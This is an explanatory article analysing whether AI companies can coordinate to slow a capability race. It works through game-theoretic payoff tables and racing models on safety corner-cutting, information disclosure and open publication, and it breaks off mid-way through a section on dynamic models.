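# Can AI companies slow a capability race by coordinating, and does open publication speed it up?

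## The argument that competition takes the choice of pace away

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers, researchers, computer chips and investment, and each gains by having more capable AI than its rivals or by having it sooner. This competition is called a capability race. Researchers have worried for a decade that it pushes every company to move faster than is safe, and by 2026 many people inside the companies shared that worry. The remedy they discuss is pacing, which means deliberately developing capabilities more slowly than possible, though not necessarily stopping, so that safety work can keep up. One company can slow down while the others remain free to choose their own speed, which is called unilateral restraint, or a common rule can limit the speed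 of every developer in the race.

The case for a common rule starts from the claim that companies and countries can hardly slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made that claim in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). They expected AI systems to take over much of AI research and so speed it up, and they described both companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

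If this argument is right, nobody chose the pace of AI development. But it rests on several premises, any of which could be false.

### The premises

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) is an early and careful statement of the argument as it applies to companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while working at OpenAI.

The argument starts from the premise that being ahead brings advantages. The first company to build a new kind of system can patent it or keep it secret, win customers who would then find it costly to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. These advantages give companies a reason to hurry even if they will compete for the lead indefinitely, especially when the gaps between them are small.

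The next premise is that safety work takes time. A careful developer tests its systems, studies how they might fail, delays some releases and drops some projects altogether. The premise is easier to accept than it looks, because it allows that safety work may well help a company build faster. The argument requires only that the same money and staff would have sped up development more if used elsewhere.

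The remaining premise is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. A car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian who never bought it, and a biased program for predicting reoffending harms defendants, although the customer is a court. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so once the possible damages exceed that amount, the threat of larger lawsuits does not make it more careful. Customers cannot make companies more careful either if they cannot judge how safe a neural network is. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer therefore ignores.

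On this argument, competition leads to a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to go faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. The companies end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

Coordination among companies can prevent the harm they do to one another and still leave much of the harm they do to everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms each decide whether to skip a round of testing. A firm that skips gains 10 in competitive position, and its two rivals lose 5 each. Skipping also adds expected harm of 3 to each of the three firms and 12 to the public. Each firm is therefore 7 better off if it skips, whatever the others do. But if all three skip, their competitive gains and losses cancel, and the added harm leaves each firm down 9 and the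 public down 36. The firms would do better to agree to test. Now suppose skipping also brings each firm 15 in earlier sales. Each firm is then 6 better off if all three skip than if all three test, so they have no incentive to agree to test, even though the public still loses 36.

Drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a lot by reaching the market early. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug makers pay for more of the harm they cause. Competition erodes safety where nothing enforces a minimum standard, and in 2019 very few laws were aimed at AI.

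In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) observed that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to "cut corners". He argued more generally that under intense competition, people will sacrifice anything of value that trades off against performance, such as privacy or relative equality. He calls this value erosion, and the freedom to choose a pace would be another example. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe responded to an old saying among historians that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. He said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group adopts a useful technology, the others must follow or lose ground to it.

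### Two games

Whether an agreement could get rivals out of a race depends on what each would gain by breaking it. A standard game theory tool for analyzing this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In a simple example, two firms, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

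| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B's payoffs are the same. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

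Promises don't help in this game, because even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A does best by breaking its own. The payoffs have to change, and any penalty for racing greater than 1 would be enough. With a penalty of 2, racing against a slow rival brings 2 instead of 4, and racing against a racer brings −1 instead of 1, so slowing is better whatever the rival does. A prisoner's dilemma therefore calls for enforcement, since somebody must be able to catch the racer and impose the penalty.

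| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does better by slowing if B slows (4 against 3) and better by racing if B races (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both race, and both firms prefer the first. Game theorists also call this the Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down hurts itself, so the agreement needs no penalty. But each firm must be confident that the other will slow, because a firm that doubts this will sensibly race.

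Askell and colleagues compare expected payoffs to find how confident A must be that B will slow before slowing is also better for A. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B slowing, then in the assurance game A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from racing. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 1 from racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

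By the same comparison, four things besides trust make cooperation easier: a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a firm that races alone, and a worse result when everyone races. If the payoff for being careful alone were 0.5 instead of 0 in the second table, A would need only believe there is a one-in-three chance that B will slow. Both tables simplify real cases, in which firms can be careful to different degrees and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its word.

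### Which game the companies are in

The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual diagnosis. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputed that diagnosis in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She began with an ordinary arms race in which a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better move whatever the other player does. She next added a chance that building by anyone destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. If that chance is 50%, a player who builds alone can expect −1, against 0 if nobody builds. A player whose rival builds can expect −6 by building too and −10 by holding back. Each player's best move is now to do whatever the other does, which makes it an assurance game. With these payoffs, the game changes when the chance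 of disaster reaches 45%, and above 90% it makes no sense to build even against a rival who is building. Grace points out that she made the payoffs up, so the percentages aren't estimates for the real AI race, but her example still shows how a risk of shared disaster can turn an arms race into an assurance game.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for the switching point. Racing against a rival who has paused stops being attractive when the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both as the decision-maker sees them. The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how much a player would hate to lose the race, so long as losing is no better than a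 pause. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about states, that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

This corrects the usual story, but it is less comforting for firms than it first appears. *D* is what the decision-maker stands to lose, and the third premise of the original argument was that a company bears only part of the damage. A company's own staff and owners would be among the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone, but not of a wave of cyberattacks on other people's hospitals, so the first table may well apply to companies for dangers of that sort. *W* is uncertain too. One reader of the essay remarked that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may value a quick win very highly.

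Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Company A may have the payoffs of the assurance game while company B, which thinks the risk is small, has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B then races whatever A does, and A, seeing this, races too. One unworried company is enough to rule out the equilibrium in which both hold back, however much goodwill A has. An agreement can rest on trust alone only if every leading developer sees the danger in much the same way. Otherwise it needs some enforcement.

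### Four things companies can be open about

Openness matters to this argument because it affects what rivals know and can do. The term covers several practices, some of which can speed up a race while others can slow it.

Capability disclosure means telling others how capable a company's systems are without revealing how it built them. It bears directly on *p*. Rivals normally see a model only some time after its developer has built it, a delay known as the deployment lag, so without disclosure a company has to guess whether others are keeping to an agreement. Disclosure gives it evidence, but can also reveal that a rival is close behind, and close rivals have more to gain by racing. Grace mentions a similar scheme, modelled on how physicists around Leo Szilard kept nuclear results from Germany in the 1940s, in which a journal would check a result and announce that it exists but withhold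 the details.

Publishing capability research gives others methods, code or trained models for building such systems, which helps followers catch up. This speeds up the field, but it also shrinks the reward for being first, which was the assumed cause of the race. We can't tell which effect is larger without evidence.

Safety publication, the sharing of methods and findings that make systems safer, has the strongest theoretical case. In one of Grace's models, a rival is racing flat out and doing no safety work of its own. AI that escapes its makers' intentions carries a 7% risk of doom and a further 7% risk of a mediocre permanent outcome. A player who invests fully in safety gives up any chance of winning, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety, because a half-safe rival is better for the player than an even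 chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the rival using the work. Safety work can also be hard to separate from capability work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it a better product.

Open weights are the trained parameters of a model, released so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. A company can release weights and keep its training methods secret, so rivals may learn less from them than from a detailed paper, while ordinary users gain far more. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. In July 2026, signatories of an industry letter defended open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology (described in Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive stressed misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, though the company said it had never advocated a ban.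 Open weights complicate a common rule because everyone receives them, including developers who have agreed to nothing.

### Objections to the race framing

Calling AI development a race may help make it one, so *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treats the race narrative as a risk in addition to those of an actual race. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that reward racing. In her analogy, cities rush to haul wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get the treasure first, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has no reason to haul in a horse just because its neighbours are doing so. Yet people cite the AI race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless, and both arguments depend on the incentives to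 race being real.

Some people who make this argument also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies fought regulation by raising the prospect of losing to China. For example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a 2024 California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The article also notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, does not mention human-level general AI or superintelligence. A lobbyist's motive does not make the argument false, and companies in the same market would compete even if nobody called it a race.

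The story's effect depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because racing is a company's best move whatever it believes about its rival. In the assurance game above, a story that lowers A's estimate of *p* from 0.6 to 0.4 moves A from slowing to racing. B sees A racing and races too, so the prediction comes true. People who think the companies are in an assurance game therefore have the most reason to be careful about how they describe the competition.

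Many historians and sociologists of technology go further and doubt that competition forces anyone's decisions. They argue that a close look at any invention shows people choosing among several possible outcomes, and that talk of inevitability excuses those people from responsibility. Dafoe replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that such close studies are poorly suited to explaining large and persistent trends, and that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort on changes the system resists.

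History supports Grace to some extent. She lists valuable technologies that societies have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also almost entirely avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. These cases are evidence against the idea that economic pressure always prevails over restraint. They are weaker evidence that one company can hold back by itself. In most of them a law or a strong taboo restrained competitors too, so they look more like shared rules, some of which arose without negotiation.

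The argument also assumes that companies benefit from being ahead. Late entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulators to decide on rules, and some studies of other industries find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Grace wrote in Time that some party could in theory get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that the winner of this one "may be advanced AI itself". Neither point shows that companies will slow down, because companies act on what they expect to gain from winning, even if they are mistaken.

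The last objection is that competition does a lot of good. Firms in a price war face a collective action problem, but their customers benefit. Competition also spurs invention and keeps any one company from dictating terms, and some critics of the July 2026 letter saw international coordination as the beginnings of tyranny. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete over everything else. That works well for testing standards but less well for pacing, since speed is one of the main things the companies compete on.

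An unrestrained race does not reliably keep power dispersed either. Askell and colleagues cite economic work in which perpetual research races tend to end in monopoly by the leader, and Dafoe's handbook chapter, also called *AI Governance* (2022), lists decentralised technological development among the values that competition can erode. Still, a speed limit set by today's leading companies could protect their lead, so outsiders would have good reason to question who set it.

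## One-shot models: why rivals cut safety to win

The two games above give each firm only two options, to slow down or to race. A real developer can skip a little testing or a lot, and how much it skips probably depends on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. It appeared first as a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. The model is one-shot, meaning that every team chooses only once, at the same moment as the others. That is a drastic simplification, but it lets us calculate how much competition reduces safety, and what happens when teams learn more about one another.

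### The set-up

Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which Armstrong and colleagues assume will be extremely powerful. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish.

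A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity is how much one company loses when another succeeds first, so it is high in any market where the winner takes nearly all the profit, even if the companies bear each other no ill will.

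### When everyone knows who is ahead

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's advantage. (In the earlier formula for catastrophe *D* was the size of a loss; here it is a lead.) The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower must go just below *s* − *D* to overtake. It would then win for certain and succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Staying behind is at least as good when

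(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without letting the follower overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower expects a payoff of 0.2 from staying behind (half of 0.4) and just under 0.2 from overtaking, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and its payoff would be higher than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. A lead of 0.5 with enmity of 0.5 would be enough for complete safety.

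If a common rule held both teams to full safety, the leader would still win, because each team's score would be its capability minus 1. In the example with enmity of 0.5, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower would be tempted to break the rule, because by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, it could win and raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The rule therefore needs enforcement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When enmity is 1, the follower also has no reason to sign, because it gets nothing with or without the rule.

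### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others. In one, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In the other, teams don't even know their own. Armstrong's group thought in 2013 that this last case was close to the state of AI research, because people knew what staff and money they had but had little idea how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

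The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Safety levels run only from 0 to 1, so capability decides the race when μ is large, and corner-cutting decides it when μ is small.

With no information, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so this adds ε*se*/μ to the team's expected payoff. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, again capped at 1.

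A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), with the same cap. Weak teams take the biggest risks. They seldom win, so the danger they add seldom counts against them. With public information, the winner's safety is *D*/*e* as before, and the overall risk is an average over all the leads that chance might produce. For a few chosen settings, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

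| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, it is never worse for teams not to know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A weak team has no special reason to take risks if it doesn't know it is weak, nor does a leader have a special reason to hurry if it can't see that a rival is close behind.

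Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that danger grows as teams know more about each other, but their analysis includes exceptions, such as the third row of the table. When capability and enmity both matter little, the race is safer if all teams can see each other's capability than if each sees only its own. Public information does worst compared with private information when capability matters a lot. With private information, a reckless winner must be a weak team, which can happen only if all the teams are weak, whereas with public information the winner is reckless if the runner-up is close. With two teams and a large μ, doubling μ cuts the risk to a quarter under private information but only to about half under public information.

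Adding teams raises the risk in most settings. With public information, this happens because the leading teams are closer together. The average gap between the top two is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. The last two rows again show an exception under private information. If only weak teams take risks, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity through joint projects or shared discoveries. They are more hesitant about keeping capabilities private, which would often lower the risk in their model but, they note, can also get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Disclosing capabilities helps build that trust in the assurance game, but the one-shot model doesn't include agreements, so it captures only the harm from disclosure.

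### What changes when luck plays a part

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the team with the higher score wins everything, even if it leads by only a millionth. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum essay, compares this to a cliff because a tiny sacrifice of safety can take a team from certain defeat to certain victory. The sacrifice therefore always looks worthwhile when the race is close.

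Without the cliff, the essay derives a gentler condition. Cutting safety benefits a team only if the percentage fall in the chance of a good outcome, divided by the percentage rise in the chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value lost when the rival wins. If a shortcut makes a team 10% more likely to win and its AI 5% less likely to turn out well, the ratio is 0.5. Against an equally safe rival, the shortcut is then worth taking if enmity is 0.7 but not if it is 0.3. If the rival is much safer, a team may do best to slow down and let it win.

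*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the original model. Two states compete to develop a dangerous military technology, with AI as a leading example. A state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how strongly a lead determines the winner. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model reduces to the original, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

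More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners on safety does little to help a team win when luck settles the outcome. Decisiveness also determines whether public information makes a race safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate, with a μ of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below. At that threshold, a team with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. The added risk from openness is not very robust even in highly decisive races. At the same μ and enmity, the original formulas, which leave no room for luck, put the risk at about 49.5% with either public or private information.

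AI's place on this scale is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be decisive when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone then knows how effort turns into progress. This suggests a high *m* for AI to the extent that companies improve it by enlarging and refining methods they already use, and a lower *m* to the extent that progress still depends on unexpected discoveries.

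### Giving up or gambling

Capability disclosure can therefore make rivals either more or less careful. If they discover that they are far apart, the laggard gains little from cutting safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they discover that they are close, both drop their precautions to get ahead. A state that suspects, but doesn't know, that it is behind can't rule out that its rival is weak too, so cutting safety might still help it win.

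Enmity makes giving up less likely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of competition between states, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the two states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A large lead can therefore be riskier than the formula *D*/*e* implies.

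Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these situations with weapons programmes and the space race:

- In the 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States could not check. It believed it was behind and began a rapid build-up.
- Most countries without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and don't try to catch up. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability and have stayed out, while North Korea, with far more hostile relations, went ahead.
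- The Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed a close competitor in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority, but now sped it up, and the first American satellite followed four months later.
- South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme from 1971 until it dismantled the programme around 1990, and its rivals did not respond with a race of their own.

These cases fit the theory but are weak tests of it. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A large, known lead should have calmed the race, yet the American total passed 1,000 by 1965. Missile numbers also measure how much a country builds, not how many precautions it skips. And countries that renounce nuclear weapons get civilian technology in return and avoid retaliation, so knowing they are behind is only one of their reasons.

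### Warnings that reveal progress

A company can also reveal its position in the race without meaning to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while helping defenders repair them. Competitors could learn from the same announcement that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that reach both defenders and competitors.

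In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability decides whether to publish proof of it. The proof doesn't reveal how advanced the laboratory is, but advanced laboratories make such discoveries more often, so a rival infers that the publisher is probably advanced. The danger gives the rival a reason to be careful, and the publisher's likely progress gives it a reason to hurry. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if rivals speed up to catch them, so they keep quiet more often. This makes a published warning weaker evidence that a laboratory is advanced.

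Suppose 60% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up after a published warning only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the warning came from an advanced laboratory. If every laboratory published its findings, the rival would always speed up. When publishing is voluntary and the reward for it is modest, enough advanced laboratories stay silent that only half of the warnings come from advanced ones. The rival is then indifferent, and speeds up after only some warnings. Doubling the reward in this range doubles both the number of warnings and the share that lead the rival to speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. Someone who looked only at the warnings would miss this, because the mix of laboratories publishing them stays the same.

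If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, Ding shows that voluntary warnings lower the expected risk, even after counting rivals' efforts to catch up. This is because the laboratory would publish nothing if it expected a warning to raise that risk. The result can fail if the laboratory also gets outside rewards for publishing. When its lead is too large to close, news of its progress discourages rivals rather than prompting them to speed up. Ding adds that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, so the mechanism remains a theoretical possibility in that case.

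### The same resources in more hands

Adding a team to the original model also adds whatever resources that team brings. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) isolates the effect of having more firms by dividing a fixed pool of resources among them. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. With more firms, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of doom if AGI arrives is higher.

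A much simpler calculation shows why. Suppose equal firms share 100 computers, and each divides its computers between speed and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the computers working on speed, and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins is the fraction of its own computers assigned to safety. Only a safe win is worth anything. With two firms, each assigns a third of its computers to speed. With five, each assigns four ninths, so the total working on speed rises from about 33 computers to 44, and the chance of disaster from 33% to 44%. Each of two firms gains less from extra speed because its own speed is already half the total. Increasing its speed by 1% improves its chance of winning by only about 0.5%, compared with about 0.8% for each of five firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, likewise finds that each laboratory races harder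 when there are more of them, in a model with numbers chosen to resemble the AI industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Similarly, in Grace's arms-race example, building alone is a loss, but holding back while a rival builds is a bigger loss. Where that is true, a believable agreement could stop the race.

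Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of competitors. Below the critical number, extra resources lower the risk because each firm can have enough for safety as well as speed. Above it, they raise the risk. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes a more extreme version, in which a large enough subsidy to one developer lets it win and still be very safe.

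These proposals follow from the models, but the models cover only the danger of the race, not what a company with few or no competitors might do with its power. A government could also easily subsidise the wrong company. A safety rule that applied to every company would avoid both problems if somebody could enforce it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Assuming a single winner probably makes the race look fiercer than it is. Several companies already earn money from advanced AI, and a firm that comes second can still do well. Lower enmity captures some of this, since at *e* = 0.2 a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety. Coming second may even have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can push firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

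The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster errs in the other direction, understating the danger, because a company in third place can also release a dangerous system. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, safety falls. Each side's precautions slow it down no matter who wins, but part of their benefit depends on who wins. If nobody knows either side's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, as long as neither would have chosen the maximum in that case. The loser is also likely to be the weaker side, which tends to take more risks.

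*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model also assumes a disaster harms every team equally. This assumption leaves out the hazard externality, so the model probably understates companies' temptation to cut corners. A company with less to lose can also make its rivals less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that even a state that would suffer greatly from a disaster takes fewer precautions when its rival would suffer less.

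One-shot models also ignore that companies can change their safety levels before AGI arrives. A company might become much more careful when its own systems start to frighten it. It might also never get the chance to think that far ahead. One reader of the 2018 essay argued that the real pressure comes from hundreds of small rounds, in which whoever invests most in capability earns the money and staff for the next one. On this view, companies cut safety to survive the year, even if they expect no final prize.

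Rivals in a one-shot model also can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that a static game of this kind leaves out observation and coordination over time, which determine what unilateral restraint achieves. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. In the one-shot game, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader instead publicly commits to full safety before the follower chooses, the follower wins by cutting its own safety only to just under 0.9, and the risk falls to about 10%. The leader loses the race, but its payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.45. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's credible commitment to caution can make its competitors more careful. But the leader in this example gains only because it still gets some benefit from a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, it would get nothing from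 the same commitment and would do better to keep racing with a 90% chance of disaster.

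## Models of racing over time: when firms would slow down on their own

Real companies can pause for a month, watch their rivals and speed up again, and their rivals know this. Models that run over time let firms react this way, while one-shot models do not. In some of the models that run over time, firms that care only about profit restrain one another without signing an agreement.

Economists first built such models to study patents. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked when a patent race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. They found that under some conditions, a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep every rival out. A follower that can never overtake the leader would spend money on research and still lose the patent, so it drops out, and the leader can slow down. The race stays competitive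 if a follower can leapfrog the leader.

Unlike a patent race, which harms only the losers, an AI race could end in a disaster that ruins the leader too. The leader therefore has a reason to slow down even when a rival is close behind.

### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) build a model around that reason. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as possible), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total past progress, and the capability frontier is the leading firm's capability.

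In the model, safety is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below this level. Above it, there is a hazard, the rate at which a disaster would occur at a given moment if none has occurred yet. The hazard can rise as the frontier gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

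Each firm's profit grows at *a* times its own speed and shrinks at *b* times its rival's speed, where *a* is larger than *b*. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per unit of time when both firms race at full speed. When both slow to the pace of safety, *g* = 0.5, profits grow at 0.5. Development costs nothing in the model, so the only disadvantage of slowing down is lost profit growth.

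Now suppose both firms are level and exactly on the safety line. Slowing together from full speed to *g* costs each of them (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) in profit growth, which is 0.5 here, and removes the hazard. If only one firm slows, it loses (1 − *g*)*a*, or 1, because its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits as before. These two amounts are the cutoffs in the main result:

| Effective hazard | With *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
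|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) | Below 0.5 | Race; lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)*a* | Above 1 | Keep pace with safety; racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium |

The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the safety line worth exactly as much to the firms as the real race, in which the hazard rises. The equilibria are Markov perfect, which means that each firm's plan depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the safety line, and must be the firm's best plan from every such set of positions, including ones the firms never expect to reach.

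Below the lower cutoff, firms prefer racing to keeping pace with safety, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to keep pace. The model includes only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses.

### How reacting changes the game

The value of reacting shows up if we first take it away. Suppose each firm had to fix its speed for ever, starting level on the line, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above it and a discount rate of 3. A profit that grows at rate *x* is then worth 1/(3 + hazard − *x*) times its present level. If both race, that is 1/(3 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.345. If both pace, there is no hazard, and it is 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. The other two cells follow in the same way:

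| Speeds fixed for ever | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

With their speeds fixed, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

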